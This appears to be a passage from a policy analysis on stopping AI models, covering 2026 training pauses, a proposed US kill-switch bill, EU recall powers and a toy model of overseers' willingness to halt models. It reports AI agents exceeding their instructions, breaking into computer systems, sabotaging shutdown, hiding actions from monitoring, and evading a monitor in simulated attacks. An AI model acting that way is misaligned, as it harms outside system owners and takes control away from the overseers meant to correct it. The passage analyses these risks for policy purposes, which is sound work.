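| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Existing products | No end date announced |

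The reasons for the pauses differed. In July, both companies were responding to break-ins that had already happened. In August, OpenAI acted because it couldn't rule out that Astra was able to attack well-defended computer systems by itself, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The September pause came within hours of OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. Hürriyet Daily News reports that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

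The companies made these pauses even though they lost time and money, so w, the chance that overseers act on what they find, is clearly above zero for research. But there are no reports that any of the pauses took a product away from customers. A delayed training run mostly hurts the company that delays it, because customers don't yet depend on a model that is still in training.

OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 while many people were using them. But OpenAI had a well-liked earlier version to return to, and Anthropic acted only because of a government order it disagreed with. Neither case shows that a developer would voluntarily withdraw a popular model if it had no good substitute.

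Companies can also hesitate when no customer is involved. The OpenAI staff who decided on 27 June not to stop a run, and those who left another running for two and a half hours on 20 September, were dealing with research agents. Dependence is therefore only one of the things that lower w, along with uncertainty and confusion.

### Who can order a stop?

If developers give too little weight to harm to outsiders, one option is to let someone else decide. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give this power to the Department of Homeland Security. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917.

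The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be technically able to stop its system's output, end users' access and suspend particular accounts. The department would order a stop and the company would carry it out, so the government would have no switch of its own, as Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains.

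The department could give an order only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. It could then go to a federal appeals court.

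The bill would also require the department, when writing its rules, to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The department would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure too. These provisions should make a stop easier to order, though a company could cite the infrastructure risk as a reason for delay.

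A company that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, which may not be enough by itself to make it comply. Engadget reports that Anthropic's revenue was $11.5 billion in a recent quarter, or about $126 million a day, so the maximum penalty is less than a sixth of the company's revenue. If most of that revenue depended on one model, paying the fine could be cheaper than obeying. The government could also go to court, which would probably worry the company more.

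The bill might not have applied to the attack that prompted it. It excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and the Hugging Face attack began in a test. One of the models was also unreleased, while the bill concerns systems that companies offer to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the same doubt. In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January 2027. Otherwise, its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

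They might do better then, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and House Democrats have chosen Lieu as chair of their caucus. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, has also called for government authority to halt the deployment of AI models that carry catastrophic risks (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

The European Commission can already request, under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A Commission spokesman told journalists on 11 September that recalls were for "extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

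The Commission has moved carefully since its powers took effect on 2 August. Its AI Office began with formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. If a provider's answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself, and it may hold a structured dialogue before requesting any measure. These steps protect providers from hasty decisions, but they are too slow to stop agents that are already breaking into computers. There are no reports that the Commission has requested a recall.

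Officials don't lose revenue when a model stops, so they have less reason than a developer to delay. But they get blamed if a hospital can't work without it, and their own offices may use the model. Moving the decision to a public authority therefore changes whose dependence matters, and could lower w if officials fear a visible disruption more than a hidden risk.

### Should every agent be recalled?

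In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) wants the US government to go much further and recall such agents until developers can fix them. He compares them to cars with defective brakes. Marcus wrote on 10 October, after the *New York Times* had reported another incident, this time at Anthropic. He already thought that OpenAI was handling its problems badly, and the same kind of incident at a second company convinced him that the fault lay in the current generation of agents.

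The argument has some force, because switching between several companies' models won't fix faults that those models share. The people whose systems the agents attack also never agreed to the risk. And Marcus's proposal is narrower than a shutdown of AI. A chatbot without internet access could keep answering questions, and an agent could keep working on files inside a closed system.

Still, the recall would remove most of the substitutes. A customer who loses one developer's agent can usually hire another's, but if all the agents are recalled at once, s may fall close to zero. If 1 percent of agents deviate, the hourly harm from each deviating agent would then have to be 99 times the value of an hour's good work to justify the recall. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many customers' agents deviate, so it is hard to say whether the recall would pass this test.

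Many of the best-documented incidents also happened in tests or training, which a recall from the market wouldn't stop. ChatGPT's usual instructions and software can make such attacks much rarer, so rates from research don't directly apply to products. The comparison with brakes is also imperfect, because a carmaker recalling a car for its brakes normally knows which part to replace, whereas no developer has a repair that would clearly make agents trustworthy. A "temporary" recall could last for years, and people could meanwhile run agents on models whose weights are public.

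The evidence so far better supports limiting agents' access to the internet than recalling them. Overseers could confine an insurer's agent to the dozen websites it needs, which would leave it useful but prevent it from attacking a stranger's server directly. A full recall would be easier to defend if customers' agents turned out to misbehave about as often as agents did in the companies' tests.

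### Making a stop easier to order

In the toy model, if dependence cuts w from 0.9 to 0.1, a copy's risk of being stopped is at most 0.1, even if detection is certain and the stop reaches every copy. That is still ten times the 0.01 risk that each person faced, but nine times out of ten the overseers would know about the misconduct and not use a working switch.

A narrower measure can stop more misconduct on average than a shutdown if overseers are more willing to use it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that they will shut a model down and an 80 percent chance that they will pause its internet access, and that the pause would stop the misconduct of 70 percent of the deviating copies. The average chance of stopping a deviating copy's misconduct is then 56 percent with the pause and 10 percent with the shutdown. During the pause, copies that write letters or summarise documents could keep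 working.

Stopping individual agents would disrupt even less. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt one request, session or agent, or a company's entire account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. But this only works on agents that somebody has caught. When Anthropic tested a monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten tests, and only eight were caught in all ten. Pausing a tool keeps the main advantage of a collective stop, because nobody has to know which agents are misbehaving.

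A substitute makes a full shutdown more acceptable, but only if customers have tested it. An insurer may believe that an earlier model can do 90 percent of its work, then discover during a shutdown that it can do only half. If 1 percent of copies deviate, the harm each must do to justify a stop rises from 9.9 to 49.5 times the value of a good copy's work. The insurer could find out sooner by regularly sending a small part of its work to the substitute. The substitute also needs enough computers to serve all customers at once. This is easier if the same developer runs it, because the stopped model's machines become free, but a model from the same developer is also more likely to share the fault.

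Overseers would probably hesitate less to stop every copy if they could quickly restore the most important uses. They could decide beforehand which customers come first, based on need and danger. A hospital that uses the model only to summarise notes, without access to other tools, might get it back within an hour. An agent that can install software on thousands of machines would stay off until engineers had found the fault.

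Some of the hesitation comes from not knowing who is in charge. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, advises companies to name the person who may stop an agent outside office hours and to record when they last tested the whole procedure. He also notes that a business using another company's model can switch off only its own connection to it. If the fault is in the weights, the business has to rely on the developer, so before signing a contract it should find out who would decide whether to stop the model.

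OpenAI's long-term aim is automatic shutdowns for severe problems, so that no one has to hesitate when an alarm goes off. Someone would still have to decide in advance which problems count as severe, and a false alarm in a product could interrupt millions of people. It would be safer to start by automatically pausing one tool and having a person decide whether to extend the pause.

Drills would help with all of these measures. An overseer could move 1% of customers to the substitute for an hour, at an announced time, and measure what they lose. If the loss is small, the overseer has evidence against the kind of exaggerated fears that may have protected large companies from prosecution. If the loss is large, the overseer learns which customers have no workable substitute while there is still time to prepare one.
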